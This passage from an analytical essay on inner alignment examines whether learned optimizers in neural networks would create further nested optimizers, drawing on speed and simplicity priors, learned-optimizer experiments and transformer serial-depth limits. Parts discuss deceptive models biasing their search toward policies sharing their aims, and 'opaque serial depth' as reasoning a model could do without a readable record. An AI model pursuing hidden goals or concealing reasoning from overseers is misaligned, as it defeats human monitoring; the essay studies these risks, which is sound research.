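Here $n$ is the number of candidate programs, $m$ the compute needed to generate one, $f$ the compute needed to run one as a test, and $l$ the compute needed to score the result. The last term, $f^{*}$, is the compute needed to run the program that the search chooses. If there are 1,000 candidates and every other quantity is 1, the total is 3,001 units.

| Change | Total cost | Saving |
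|---|---|---|
| None | 3,001 | – |
| The final run takes half as long | 3,000.5 | 0.5 |
| The search stops one candidate earlier | 2,998 | 3 |
| Every candidate runs twice as fast | 2,500.5 | 500.5 |

Making the chosen program faster saves almost no time (a further 0.5 if one counts the program's own test run). Stopping the search a little sooner saves more, so time pressure favors a search that accepts the first program that is good enough.

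The same arithmetic applies when the chosen program is an optimizer. Suppose it searches for 50 units each time it runs, while the other 999 candidates take 1 unit each. It runs twice, once as a test and once at the end, so the total rises from 3,001 units to 3,099, or about 3 percent. Finding a faster program by testing 33 more candidates would take 99 units, slightly more than the 98 it could save. A time penalty on the whole computation would therefore not remove the optimizer unless a faster program that did the job could be found with little extra searching.

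But speed pressure still limits what the typical candidate can be. If all 1,000 candidates searched for 50 units, the total would be 52,050. A time penalty would let a network run into an optimizer occasionally, but not test hundreds of them. This partly answers another objection to Hubinger's argument, that gradient descent can modify the inner learning procedure directly, so a time penalty in the loss ought to constrain that procedure too. The penalty does constrain the procedure, but mostly through the average time candidates take and hardly at all through the time the winner takes.

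The formula also assumes that the winner runs only once after the search. If it ran 10,000 times, the total would be 13,000 units, and halving its running time would cut 5,000. Speed pressure would then carry over fairly well, since an optimizer that took 50 units per run would use 500,000 units over those runs. Speed pressure carries over least when a network devises a program for one input and then discards it. A network that learns a rule from examples and applies it to a long series of cases benefits much more from a fast rule.

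### Attempts to make the bias carry over

Ideally, the bias would reproduce itself. Let $P$ be a bias over programs, and let $g(P)$ be the bias used internally by whichever search scores best under $P$. A bias that reproduces itself perfectly is a fixed point, $g(P) = P$. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* raises the same question about training in general, calling it the "Tiling Training Processes Problem": which training processes produce models that would use the same training process? The name alludes to the Tiling Agents Problem, which concerns agents that build successors with the same guarantees as themselves.

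The 2022 project looked for fixed points among dovetailers, which are very simple searches over programs. A dovetailer runs the first program on a list for one step, then adds the second program and runs both for a step, and so on until some program finishes with a correct answer. Long programs join late, because there are exponentially many shorter ones ahead of them, and slow programs finish late. A dovetailer therefore picks roughly the program with the lowest value of

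$$a\,t + b\,2^{\ell},$$

where $t$ is the program's running time, $\ell$ is its length in bits, and the weights $a$ and $b$ depend on how fast the dovetailer adds programs and how long it runs each one. Even this crude search favours both speed and simplicity, which gave some hope that a mixture of the two might be stable.

The function $g$ has jumps, and the standard theorems that guarantee a fixed point generally need a function without them. Suppose one program is 5 bits long and takes 100 steps, and another is 7 bits long and takes 10. With both weights at 1, the scores are 132 and 138, so the slow program wins. If $a$ rises to 1.1, the scores become 142 and 139, and the program that is ten times as fast wins instead. The same kind of jump occurs when choosing among searches. The number of bits needed to write down the weights is also erratic, since a ratio of 99 to 100 takes more bits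 than a ratio of 1 to 1 and behaves almost identically. Strong pressure for speed would also probably favour a better-informed search than dovetailing, so a fixed point among dovetailers might not reveal much about networks.

Another idea was to restrict the circuits so that each gate can send its output to at most one place, which makes the circuit a tree. The parts of a tree cannot share components, so if the part that handles one task is larger than necessary, a smaller one can replace it without disturbing the rest. The smallest tree for a family of tasks therefore consists of the smallest trees for the individual tasks, and the bias does seem to carry over.

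Under this restriction, the circuit must recompute a result every time it needs it. If a computation has 20 stages and each uses the previous stage's result twice, a tree needs about half a million copies of the first stage. Even a circuit that adds two bits ordinarily sends the same signal to more than one gate. The researcher thought the restriction would probably prevent generalization and leave something close to a lookup table. A commenter suggested storing ordinary circuits but penalizing them by the size of the equivalent tree. This saves only memory, because it still penalizes reuse. Search over programs depends heavily on reuse, since the same machinery has to test one candidate after another. The restriction therefore appears to preserve the bias largely by making inner search require too large a circuit.

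A third proposal would give the network access to a box that takes in a program, runs it on training examples chosen by the designers, and returns its average loss. Computation inside the box would count for less, so $f^{*}$ would make up more of the total. If $f$ and $l$ counted at 1 percent of their full amount, the total in the example would fall from 3,001 to 1,021, but halving $f^{*}$ would still reduce it by only 0.5. Even if computation inside the box didn't count at all, generating the candidates would take 1,000 units, and the pressure would favour programs that are quick to generate, which seems much like favouring simple ones.

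The box would also weaken the useful pressure on the average candidate. If every candidate searched for 50 units, the total would be 1,560 with the discounted box instead of 52,050, so the box would greatly reduce the speed penalty for trying inner optimizers. The researcher also worried that a network might disguise unrelated computations as programs to get the discount, and that designers would not know which training examples to put in the box for a natural task with no obvious sub-tasks.

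The project also considered making the levels explicit. The network would either answer directly or output a learning program, and the penalty would count only the running time of the last program in the chain. But if the network receives the question first, it can compute the answer itself without penalty and output a program that just prints it. Without any information about the question, the network has no basis for tailoring a program to it.

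A later comment on Christiano's question is more hopeful, and relies on judging the search method instead of penalizing slow computation. Suppose developers had a safe way to search, and the people evaluating a network's forecasts understood why it was safe. When two forecasts disagreed, the evaluators would trust the one from the safe inner search, and training would reward the network for searching that way. The comment calls it "totally unclear" whether speed penalties could work recursively like this. The scheme seems to require evaluators who can tell how a network arrived at its forecast.

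### Other guarantees, and networks in practice

Properties other than speed may also fail to carry over. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) proposes training a model against an adversary that describes situations in which the model would behave unacceptably. Hubinger lists meta-learning, in which a model runs its own learning process, among the hard cases. A model with the right objective might still search in a way that returns a bad policy. For example, it might have learned to pick the policy with the lowest expected loss, and a guarantee that the model itself isn't deceptive would not cover that policy. A deceptive model could also skew the search towards policies that share its aims. A developer who had verified a first-level optimizer would therefore still have to check what it finds.

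Whether networks come to run such searches without anyone intending it is a separate question. Both of Hubinger's posts quote a DeepMind technical report by Ortega and colleagues, which states that meta-learning can arise spontaneously when a learner of limited capacity trains on data from a single source. A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* objected that the report shows only that training on one source can be equivalent to training on several, and does not discuss trained models that search. Hubinger accepted this reading of the proof but still thought that a model can learn a learning algorithm even when its task isn't explicitly about learning, and that a learning algorithm is a kind of search. Under the strict definition of an optimizer, however, a learning algorithm need not be a search, because a network can update an estimate by a fixed formula without comparing candidates.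 The report is therefore reasonable evidence that learning can arise without anyone intending it, but much weaker evidence that a search over programs can.

Trained networks also differ from smallest circuits. *Open question* treats the problem as having little importance in itself, because nearly all realistic training procedures strongly favour simplicity. Ordinary training doesn't penalise computation either. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of arithmetic whether or not it uses the results, so the layers limit serial computation but create no pressure to use less than the limit. The 2022 project found a similar weakness in penalties on circuit depth, which constrain the part of the circuit that handles the hardest task but let the other parts use unnecessary steps. A second-level search that fits in the available layers would therefore face even less pressure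 for speed than the smallest-circuit argument assumes.

Hubinger suggests that a fast search may have to select partly for simplicity, if simple patterns generate most real data. Pressure for speed on the network could then become pressure for simplicity on whatever it finds, which can favour optimizers, as in the case from compression. But the dovetailer shows how hard it would be for such a search to reach an optimizer. If the shortest working search procedure is 30 bits longer than a rule of thumb that does the job, a blind search reaches it after about a billion times as many candidates. A network could get there sooner by assembling a search from parts that training had already provided, but the more of the procedure training provides, the closer the result comes to nested search. Hubinger's argument makes a second level possible under pressure for speed, but thinking one likely would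 also require some account of how a fast inner search would reach an optimizer before it reached something simpler that worked.

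## The case that training and the learned optimizer both work against a further level

Ordinary training fixes the amount of computation a network can use, so it favours search only if search improves the score more than other uses of that computation would. A second search is harder to justify because it must use part of the first search's share. Even where a second level would improve the score, training may be unable to reach it through small improvements, and a capable learned optimizer may avoid creating a rival.

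### Search has to pay for itself

Vendrov starts from a difference between how people and gradient descent choose programs. Programmers usually look for a short program that solves the problem exactly, because their own time costs more than the computer's. With unlimited computing power, the shortest such program is usually a search with a simple objective. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Bogosort is probably one of the shortest sorting programs possible, but it would take about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ shuffles on average to sort 20 different items. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of a program's simplicity, also ignores running time and counts only the program's length.

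In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov pictures gradient descent as finding the best approximate solution that uses at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A shorter program has no advantage under these limits, while a search uses up operations that could have gone into better heuristics. He thinks gradient descent favours short descriptions far too weakly, if at all, to make up for this.

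His illustrative budget is 5 billion operations per run. A network that compares 100 answers can use 50 million operations to judge each one. If the network instead compares 100 programs that each compare 100 answers, it has only 500,000 operations for each of the 10,000 answers. The second level would help only if the programs were so much better at choosing which answers to consider that this made up for the cruder judgements. The network could save computation by testing only a few programs, but then it would be less likely to find one that searches well.

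One commenter defended the pressure for simplicity without assuming that gradient descent favors short programs. A simple behavior leaves many weights free to vary, so a larger share of weight settings produces it, and training from a random start is more likely to reach it. Vendrov replied with the example of a model that is a single square matrix. Some simple behaviors, such as those that merge different inputs, may each occupy a larger share of the settings than any one complicated behavior, but almost every random matrix keeps its inputs distinct, so the pull towards simplicity is negligible. The commenter had already allowed that the claim depends on how models are grouped into behaviors, and the exchange did not settle the matter. Even if the commenter is right, the argument applies only to weights, not to the programs that a network finds at runtime.

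Another commenter expected networks to combine the two approaches by learning many heuristics and using them to search efficiently. Vendrov agreed that they might, but he would not call five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters very search-like, because the result would depend almost entirely on whatever set the starting point and the error signal. Wentworth objected that people solve hard problems mainly by thinking about sub-problems and analogies, which he still counted as search. Vendrov thought that someone who weighs a few dozen possibilities is hardly searching compared with algorithms that evaluate millions.

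Replacing broad search with heuristics matters more at the second level than at the first. A network that considers only a handful of promising candidates can still be a useful first-level optimizer. But when the candidates are programs, such a small set will include an optimizer only if the network's heuristics already favor optimizers. In that case, training would have designed most of the inner search, much as in nested search.

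Critics also asked what a system as capable as a human could be doing if it didn't search. Vendrov answered with the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which he considered superhuman and thought very unlikely to weigh many possible actions before it moves. He was less sure about AlphaZero's network without its tree search, since it was trained to imitate the results of a search. He also attributed human success mainly to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge, rather than to individual skill at searching. One critic accepted that culture matters but thought search was obviously important too.

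### Where search might still win

Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. No shortcut works there, so search takes little compute compared with the alternatives, and a mild preference for simplicity could be enough for training to favour it. But random mazes don't favour a second level, because the same method finds the route through every maze, and the network can learn that method once and reuse it. A second level would be favoured only in tasks where the best search method also changes unpredictably, such as puzzles with new rules each time. Even then, a slow but general search might be good enough.

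He also limits his argument to selection and accepts that gradient descent may favour control, including hierarchical control, in which one controller sets a target for another. In a walking robot, one part of the network might choose a speed and another might adjust the legs to hold it. The two parts have different targets, but neither compares candidates, and training built both. *Selection vs Control* adds that a controller need not represent its goal explicitly, so it can fall outside the strict definition of an optimizer for that reason too.

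Some researchers think the line between search and control matters less than this suggests. One contributor to *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a discussion of networks that appear to develop their own learning procedures, compared the question to calculus, where simple linear estimates can come very close to the exact answer. A network might similarly approximate search well using parts that only do control. Demski later argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search. Under such a definition, Vendrov's argument rules out much less at either level, but finding a second level would also be much less significant.

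His remaining exception is for training that must pass through a bottleneck, as evolution passes through the genome. He thinks future networks might face one, for example if training ran on many machines with slow connections between them. A bottleneck could help a second level in particular, because a program found at runtime takes up no space in the weights. If a network needed twenty different search procedures, one compact method for finding them might take less space than all twenty. But the network would have to find the right procedure again on every run, which uses more of the computation that Vendrov treats as scarce.

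### Why build a learner that already exists?

A separate objection is that an inner learning algorithm would be redundant. A reinforcement learning algorithm already tracks which actions lead to reward and adjusts the network accordingly, so it seems odd for it to build a second reinforcement learning algorithm inside the network when it could make its own estimates accurate instead. Alignment researchers have offered several answers to this objection.

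The outer algorithm may receive rewards too rarely to learn quickly. If a robot earns a reward only for a finished chair, an inner learner with its own reward for each attached leg would get feedback much sooner. The outer algorithm may also learn at the wrong pace, whereas an inner learner could adjust its own. A sceptic noted that people have designed many schemes for adjusting the pace of learning, some simple, but none obviously good.

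A stronger reason is that the outer algorithm can't learn from an action until the network has taken it and received the reward. If choosing a good action requires learning something from the current situation, the network has to do that learning itself. One critic replied that an algorithm could update the weights after every observation, and later doubted that anything inside a single time step should be called learning. The counterexample was language modelling, where a network has to work out from the text so far what the writer is trying to do. The critic conceded that this is learning in the everyday sense, but not that it requires an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

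Weights may also be a poor place to store short-lived information. Suppose a network must choose between two slot machines with unknown odds. It needs only four numbers, the plays and wins for each machine, which it can easily update in its activations. Encoding them in the weights by small gradient steps could be much harder. Finally, a narrow learner can be faster than a general one. In OpenAI's Dactyl project, PPO, a general algorithm, trained a network to adapt to many variations of a robot hand. One commenter guessed that the network adapts several orders of magnitude faster than PPO could by retraining it. PPO would also work for the computer game Dota 2, where the network's method would be useless.

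These answers explain why training might build a first learner, but most of them don't explain why that learner would build a second. The first learner already works while the network is running, stores what it learns in the activations, may have its own source of frequent feedback, and learns at a pace that training has tuned, so there is little reason to add another learner to make up for the slowness of gradient descent.

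Specialization still applies, because even a fast learner may be more general than a particular situation requires. But once Dactyl's network has identified the hand it is controlling, it needs a policy for moving that hand, and that policy need not learn or search. A further learner would help only if something remained to be learned quickly and repeatedly, for example if the friction in the joints kept changing in a pattern specific to that hand. The network could then learn the pattern and build a method of adapting to it, though this would not help if the general method it got from training was already fast enough.

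The slot-machine example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because keeping a tally is learning without search. One sceptic compared it to a Pong player that looks at the ball before moving the paddle, since both simply use what they observe. A network could contain several layers of such learning without containing a mesa-mesa-optimizer in the strict sense.

### Getting there by small steps

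Gradient descent changes weights according to their immediate effect on the loss, so if a partly formed second level makes the network worse, training will tend to remove it even if the finished version would be excellent.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates the problem. Suppose a network's attempt to assemble an inner optimizer uses computation worth 5 points of score and gains 20 points when the result works. If it works with probability $p$, the average gain is

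$$20p - 5,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25 percent. A network that succeeds 90 percent of the time gains 13 points on average, but one that succeeds 10 percent of the time loses 3, so training would discourage the attempts before they became reliable. The first search therefore has to become good at finding programs for some other reason. It might do so by finding simple rules, which are useful from the start. Once it was reliable enough, optimizers might come within its reach, but simple rules would by then be doing much of the work that might have justified them.

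Research on learned optimizers gives some idea of the difficulty. A learned optimizer is a small network that replaces the hand-written rule for updating another network's weights. Engineers train it on purpose, a process they call meta-training. If $\lambda$ stands for its weights and $\theta_i(\lambda)$ for the network it produces on task $i$, meta-training looks for

$$\lambda^{*} = \arg\min_{\lambda} \sum_i L_i\big(\theta_i(\lambda)\big),$$

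where $L_i$ is the loss on that task. Changing $\lambda$ changes every update, and each update affects all the later ones. To calculate the overall effect, one has to multiply together the effects of the individual steps. If each step magnifies a small change by 10 percent, 100 steps magnify it nearly 14,000 times. If each step shrinks it by 10 percent, less than 0.003 percent remains.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) dealt with this sensitivity in *VeLO* by testing many slightly altered versions of their optimizer and averaging the results, because ordinary gradients often make meta-training extremely unstable. Meta-training took around four weeks on a cluster and used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). VeLO did very well on a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks. On about half of them, Adam, a standard hand-written optimizer, needed more than four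 times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same loss, even with a tuned step size.

VeLO did worse on tasks less like those it was trained on. It fell behind standard methods on networks with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-written optimizers on four larger tasks. The hand-written optimizers used their default settings, so the comparison didn't depend on tuning them. VeLO had the lowest training loss on the molecular graph task, but on image recognition its training loss was more than twice Adam's. VeLO must also be given the number of training steps in advance, and a poor choice could keep it from reaching the target.

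In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report a method that needs much less computing. They meta-trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours, using only 8-by-8-pixel images, and it then trained a language model about a million times larger than anything it had been trained on. They put VeLO's limit at about 600 million parameters, slightly above the figure Metz and colleagues give.

| | VeLO | Celo2 |
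|---|---|---|
| Computing used in meta-training | About 4,000 TPU-months | 4.5 GPU-hours |
| Practice tasks | A very wide range, including image, text and optimizer training | Four small image-classification tasks |
| What the optimizer learns | The update rule and the size of its steps | The update rule only |
| What the user supplies | The length of the run | The step size and its schedule |
| Large language models | Unstable at 8 billion parameters | Stable at 1.3 billion parameters |

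The two figures are not directly comparable, because with Celo2 the user has to choose the step size, and the full version adds hand-designed parts. These are a standard rule for some of the weights and a procedure that evens out the directions of each update. The same procedure is central to Muon, a hand-written optimizer. When Moudgil and colleagues gave Celo2 the same scaling as Muon, so that the two differed only in whether a learned rule produced the update, their final losses on a small language model were 3.3559 and 3.3564. The learned rule made almost no difference in that test, although a version of Celo2 without the additions also trained the model stably.

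Metz and colleagues also ran something close to a deliberate test of a second level when they used the trained VeLO to train other learned optimizers. In small experiments it often matched or beat Adam, though in one case training broke down. They then used it at full scale, on roughly 4,000 machines, to train a new optimizer with VeLO's own design. Training improved at first and then quickly diverged. VeLO did better with an older, simpler design, which kept improving throughout the run. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach", even though VeLO's practice tasks had included training other learned optimizers.

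Training VeLO was much easier than creating a second level inside a network that nobody had designed for the purpose. VeLO's engineers set out to train an optimizer, and they supplied the objective, the gradients and a large cluster. In other ways, the comparison overstates the difficulty of a second level. VeLO was meant to train almost any network, while an inner optimizer might only have to solve one narrow kind of sub-problem. Metz and colleagues could train a learned optimizer for a small test problem in a couple of hours on four TPUs. A search inside a network would probably also take far fewer steps, so small changes would compound less. Ten steps that each magnify a change by 10 percent magnify it only 2.6 times in total.

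The compute used to train VeLO is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum, and Celo2 shows how much less compute a learned optimizer needs when people supply its other components. Inside a network, training would have to produce those components, which would make a second level easier to reach but bring it closer to nested search.

### Would a capable optimizer create a rival?

The learned optimizer's own goals might also prevent a further level. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* argues that the risk depends on how competent the optimizer is. An optimizer of low competence can't create another one. A highly competent optimizer can, but it would do so deliberately, because it expected the new optimizer to serve its own objective, and it would know how to ensure this. The danger comes from optimizers in between, which can create another but either can't control it or don't realize that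 creating it is a mistake. The paper compares them to people who can develop a dangerous technology but lack the wisdom to handle it.

Competence probably grows during training, so a network might pass through this middle range before becoming highly competent. How long it stays there would depend on whether its judgement develops as fast as its ability to build things. One commenter thought that the methods for aligning a model might also work for aligning an optimizer it creates, which would narrow the gap between the ability to create an optimizer and the ability to control it. Another proposed making alignment "hereditary" by teaching a model to create optimizers safely and to teach each new optimizer the same method. The author worried that even an aligned model could create a misaligned optimizer by mistake midway through training.

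The competence argument assumes that the optimizer can foresee what its creation will do. This assumption suits an agent that plans about the world, but not a search that only scores programs by how well they match the examples in a prompt. Such a search could pick a program with a harmful goal because it matched the examples, just as gradient descent can pick a harmful network because it has a low loss. The search might be very good at matching examples without representing rivals at all. High competence at the task therefore doesn't guarantee the caution that the argument depends on.

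In the 2023 note that called the post confused, the author also wrote that it doesn't deal with important parts of the alignment problem and that avoiding mesa-optimizers now sounds like never building powerful AI. Several commenters had made a similar objection, arguing that any powerful AI would need to plan. The author still thought the post came close to some important problems, such as robust delegation, which is the problem of how an agent can hand work to a successor and rely on it to stay faithful. The note doesn't mention the three ranges of competence, so they have to be judged on the reasoning behind them, but the author no longer vouches for the post as a whole.

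*It Can't Be Mesa-Optimizers All The Way Down*, a post by a student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reaches a related conclusion without dividing optimizers by competence. It combines the usual claim that an optimizer can produce a mesa-optimizer with a different goal with the claim that sufficiently strong optimizers become coherent, meaning they come to pursue a single, consistent set of preferences. If both are true, a strong optimizer should tend not to create rivals, or at least should not let them succeed, because a successful rival would divert resources to its own goal and the system would no longer be pursuing one set of preferences.

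The paper also covers the case where a rival does appear. If the original optimizer keeps control, its goal still largely prevails. If the rival wins, it becomes the optimizer in charge and could create a rival of its own. Either this series ends with an optimizer that never loses control, or control can keep changing hands and lasting coherence is impossible. The paper's title refers to this choice between an endless chain of successful rivals and long-term coherence.

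The second premise is more controversial, and the author notes that people have argued both sides. Even if it is true, it describes very strong optimizers, and a search that runs briefly inside a network may never get close to that strength. The author also wonders whether a newly created optimizer still counts as part of the one that made it. If it doesn't, the original could remain coherent while its creation pursued a different goal. An optimizer that reliably avoids creating rivals may also have to know how to align whatever it creates. In that case, the argument may only restate the point that powerful AI systems will have their own alignment problem.

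One commenter rejected the second premise, saying that complete coherence is a limit that no real system reaches. The commenter cited the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in mathematical logic. Roughly, an agent that relies on formal proofs can't in general prove that everything a successor proves by the same rules will be true, so it can't fully justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. The commenter concluded that a more powerful successor will inevitably have somewhat different values. But the obstacle limits only what an agent can prove about its successor, so it doesn't show that the successor's values must differ. An agent might also trust a successor because of good evidence, without a proof.

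Another commenter asked whether the human body is a stack of mesa-optimizers, since cells sometimes compete against the body's interests. The reply was that evolution shaped both cells and people through the same genes, so a person did not produce their cells by optimizing. Nested search in a network has the same structure. The outer search does not control whether the inner one is created, so neither the competence argument nor the coherence argument gives a reason to expect the outer search to prevent it.

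Both arguments also apply only to new optimizers that would work against the one that built them. An optimizer that needs good delivery routes has no reason to avoid building a route-finder that reliably minimizes distance, and a highly competent optimizer would be better at building one. The route-finder would still be a mesa-mesa-optimizer. If the arguments are right, strong optimizers will seldom create successors that work against them, but they may create ones that serve their goals whenever that is useful.

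## How much nested optimization fits in a single forward pass

A transformer often has several dozen layers. Each layer does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel, but a calculation that depends on another's result generally has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be. This limit is the network's serial depth, and any search inside a forward pass has to fit within it, including a search that another search has set up.

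A longer input does not overcome the limit. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in parallel. The computation for one token can use only what lower layers worked out about that token and earlier ones. Results therefore never move from a higher layer to a lower one within a forward pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a result from a higher layer can reach a lower one only if the network writes it out as a token and reads it back in, which begins a new forward pass.

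### A budget of layers

Suppose that a network runs an outer search of 5 steps and that each step calls an inner search. The inner search takes 4 steps of 2 layers each. The outer search needs another 2 layers per step for bookkeeping, such as recording the result and choosing what to try next. The total is

$$5 \times (4 \times 2 + 2) = 50$$

layers, which fits comfortably in a network of 80. A third level with the same structure does not fit, because each 2-layer step of the inner search becomes a search of its own that takes 10 layers. The total is then $5 \times (4 \times 10 + 2) = 210$.

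These numbers are invented, and modest changes to them matter a good deal:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels in sequence | 5 × (4 × 2 + 2) | 50 |
| The same, plus a final run of the chosen inner search | 50 + 4 × 2 | 58 |
| Three levels with the same structure | 5 × (4 × 10 + 2) | 210 |
| Three levels with only 3 steps at each | 3 × (3 × 8 + 2) | 78 |
| Two levels, with all outer candidates tested at once | 4 × 2 + 2 | 10 |

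The 58-layer arrangement would contain a mesa-mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, because after five outer steps, each testing a candidate search procedure, it runs the best one on the target problem. The 50-layer network does only the nested search.

The steps multiply only if the network takes them one after another. The network in the board-game example could instead evaluate every pair of move and reply at once, which is 900 positions if there are 30 moves and 30 replies to each. It would then find the worst outcome for each move and pick the move whose worst outcome is best. Nesting adds very little depth here, but it multiplies the width. Looking one more turn ahead would require evaluating 27,000 positions. The extra width uses up the operations that Vendrov considers scarce. The network must also list the candidates beforehand, so a search that uses the result of one trial to choose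 the next, as gradient descent does, still has to run in sequence.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, and the computation cannot return to an earlier layer. (Looped networks, which reuse their layers, are an exception.) To run its inner step 20 times in sequence, the 50-layer network therefore needs 20 copies of that step at different depths, and training has to produce every copy. This weakens the argument from compression, which relies on one short description serving for every step.

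A program that the network finds at runtime takes even more computation, because the network needs more general machinery to read the program from the activations and execute it.

### Counting the steps inside a layer

"Layer" is a loose unit, since one layer of a transformer involves many operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore borrow a measure from complexity theory. They break the network's computation down into a circuit of simple operations on at most two numbers each. Adding up 1,024 numbers then takes 10 rounds, because each round can add them only in pairs. The depth of the function $f_\theta$ that a network with weights $\theta$ computes is

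$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute the function and $P$ over the paths through a circuit. The circuits may not be vastly larger than the network. Without that condition, a gigantic lookup table would make almost any function look shallow.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of serial computation that does not pass through anything people can read, such as a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues study it to learn how much reasoning a model could do without leaving a record. In an ordinary transformer, it equals the depth of one forward pass, which is also the number of serial steps available for nested search.

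Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so researchers calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtained bounds ranging from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound for the 1-billion-parameter model to 1,954. They counted any operation on two 32-bit numbers as a single step and merged steps wherever they could. Depths are therefore comparable only when they are calculated under the same rules.

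Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also give a rough formula for standard transformers:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width (how many numbers represent each token) and $S$ the length of the input in tokens. For 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 86 sequential steps, for a total of 6,880. Doubling the width adds less than 5 percent to the total, while doubling the layers doubles it. Making a network bigger therefore increases its capacity for parallel search far more than its capacity for sequential search, unless its designers add layers.

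At 86 steps per layer, the 50-layer nested search takes 4,300 steps and the three-level search about 18,000. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000 steps, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. These figures overstate the room for search. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest open models, 12,200 steps come from a procedure that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. The procedure uses no learned weights, so it could hardly be part of a learned search. Sheffield and colleagues consider its effect on the total a flaw in their measure.

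Depth is growing slowly. Among open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used on each pass. Sheffield and colleagues project that if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow about 22 percent per year, doubling every three to four years. At that rate, going from the equivalent of 80 layers to the 210 that the three-level search requires would take about five years.

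A change of design could increase depth more quickly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The company's models in between may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. A threefold increase would be slightly larger than an increase from 80 layers to 210.

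### What fixed depth rules out

Complexity theory gives a limit that doesn't depend on guessing how many layers an optimization step takes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, along with gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1. Their size may grow only polynomially with the length of the input, for instance as its cube. Enough processors working in parallel could solve any of these problems in constant time.

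Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the result to transformers being designed to do as much as possible in parallel. This parallelism makes training at massive scale practical, and they expect any other architecture that scales as well to face similar restrictions.

The proof assumes that numbers inside the network are limited to on the order of $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of $n$ tokens. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so the assumption is realistic for networks that calculate with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the limit to precision far beyond anything practical, so more exact arithmetic is unlikely to avoid it.

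A small, fixed number of nested searches stays inside TC⁰, provided that a fixed-depth circuit can evaluate a single combination of candidates. With $n$ candidates at each of $k$ levels, there are $n^k$ combinations, which is polynomial in $n$ when $k$ is fixed, and comparing them adds only a fixed number of layers per level.

The answer changes if the number of levels can grow with the input. Suppose two players take turns choosing left or right, and the input lists the winner at each final position. A ten-turn game has 1,024 final positions, and a network could find who wins with best play by working backwards through ten rounds of comparisons. No fixed number of layers is enough for games of every length, unless TC⁰ contains every problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Most theorists believe it doesn't, but nobody has proved this, so such results are stated "under standard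 conjectures".

Fixed depth limits even a single optimizer with nothing nested inside it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of making a series of choices whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely held conjectures, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's size can solve this problem in general. A single forward pass therefore cannot contain a fully general planner. It can contain planners that work on small problems, or that give good answers to many problems and fail on the rest.

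Letting the depth grow slowly with the input length *n* makes a large difference to some other problems. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) analyses transformers whose number of layers increases with $\log n$. These can decide whether two points in a network of links are connected, and can keep track of a system that moves between a limited number of states. No transformer of fixed depth can do either for inputs of every length, again under standard conjectures. So few layers can be enough for the connection problem because each round doubles the length of the paths covered. The first round finds points that are two links apart, the second joins those pairs to reach four links, and ten rounds cover paths of about 1,000 links.

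The shortcut works because any two stretches of a path combine into a longer stretch. A search in which each trial depends on the result of the previous one has no obvious shortcut like this. The same paper reports that the depths its theory requires for tracking states closely match those that transformers needed in training, so limits of this sort also matter for finite inputs.

The theorems exclude unlimited nested search and general methods that work at any size, but they do not prevent a second level of optimization, such as an 80-layer network running one short search that picks another. Whether a network does this depends on the specific numbers of layers involved and on what training can find.

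### A transformer that trains a transformer

The best existence proof comes from Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023). *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* describes TINT, a transformer of fewer than 2 billion parameters that runs a second transformer of 125 million parameters inside itself. Within one forward pass, TINT trains the smaller model on part of the input, then uses the improved version to make predictions about the rest. The researchers constructed TINT by hand rather than finding it through training.

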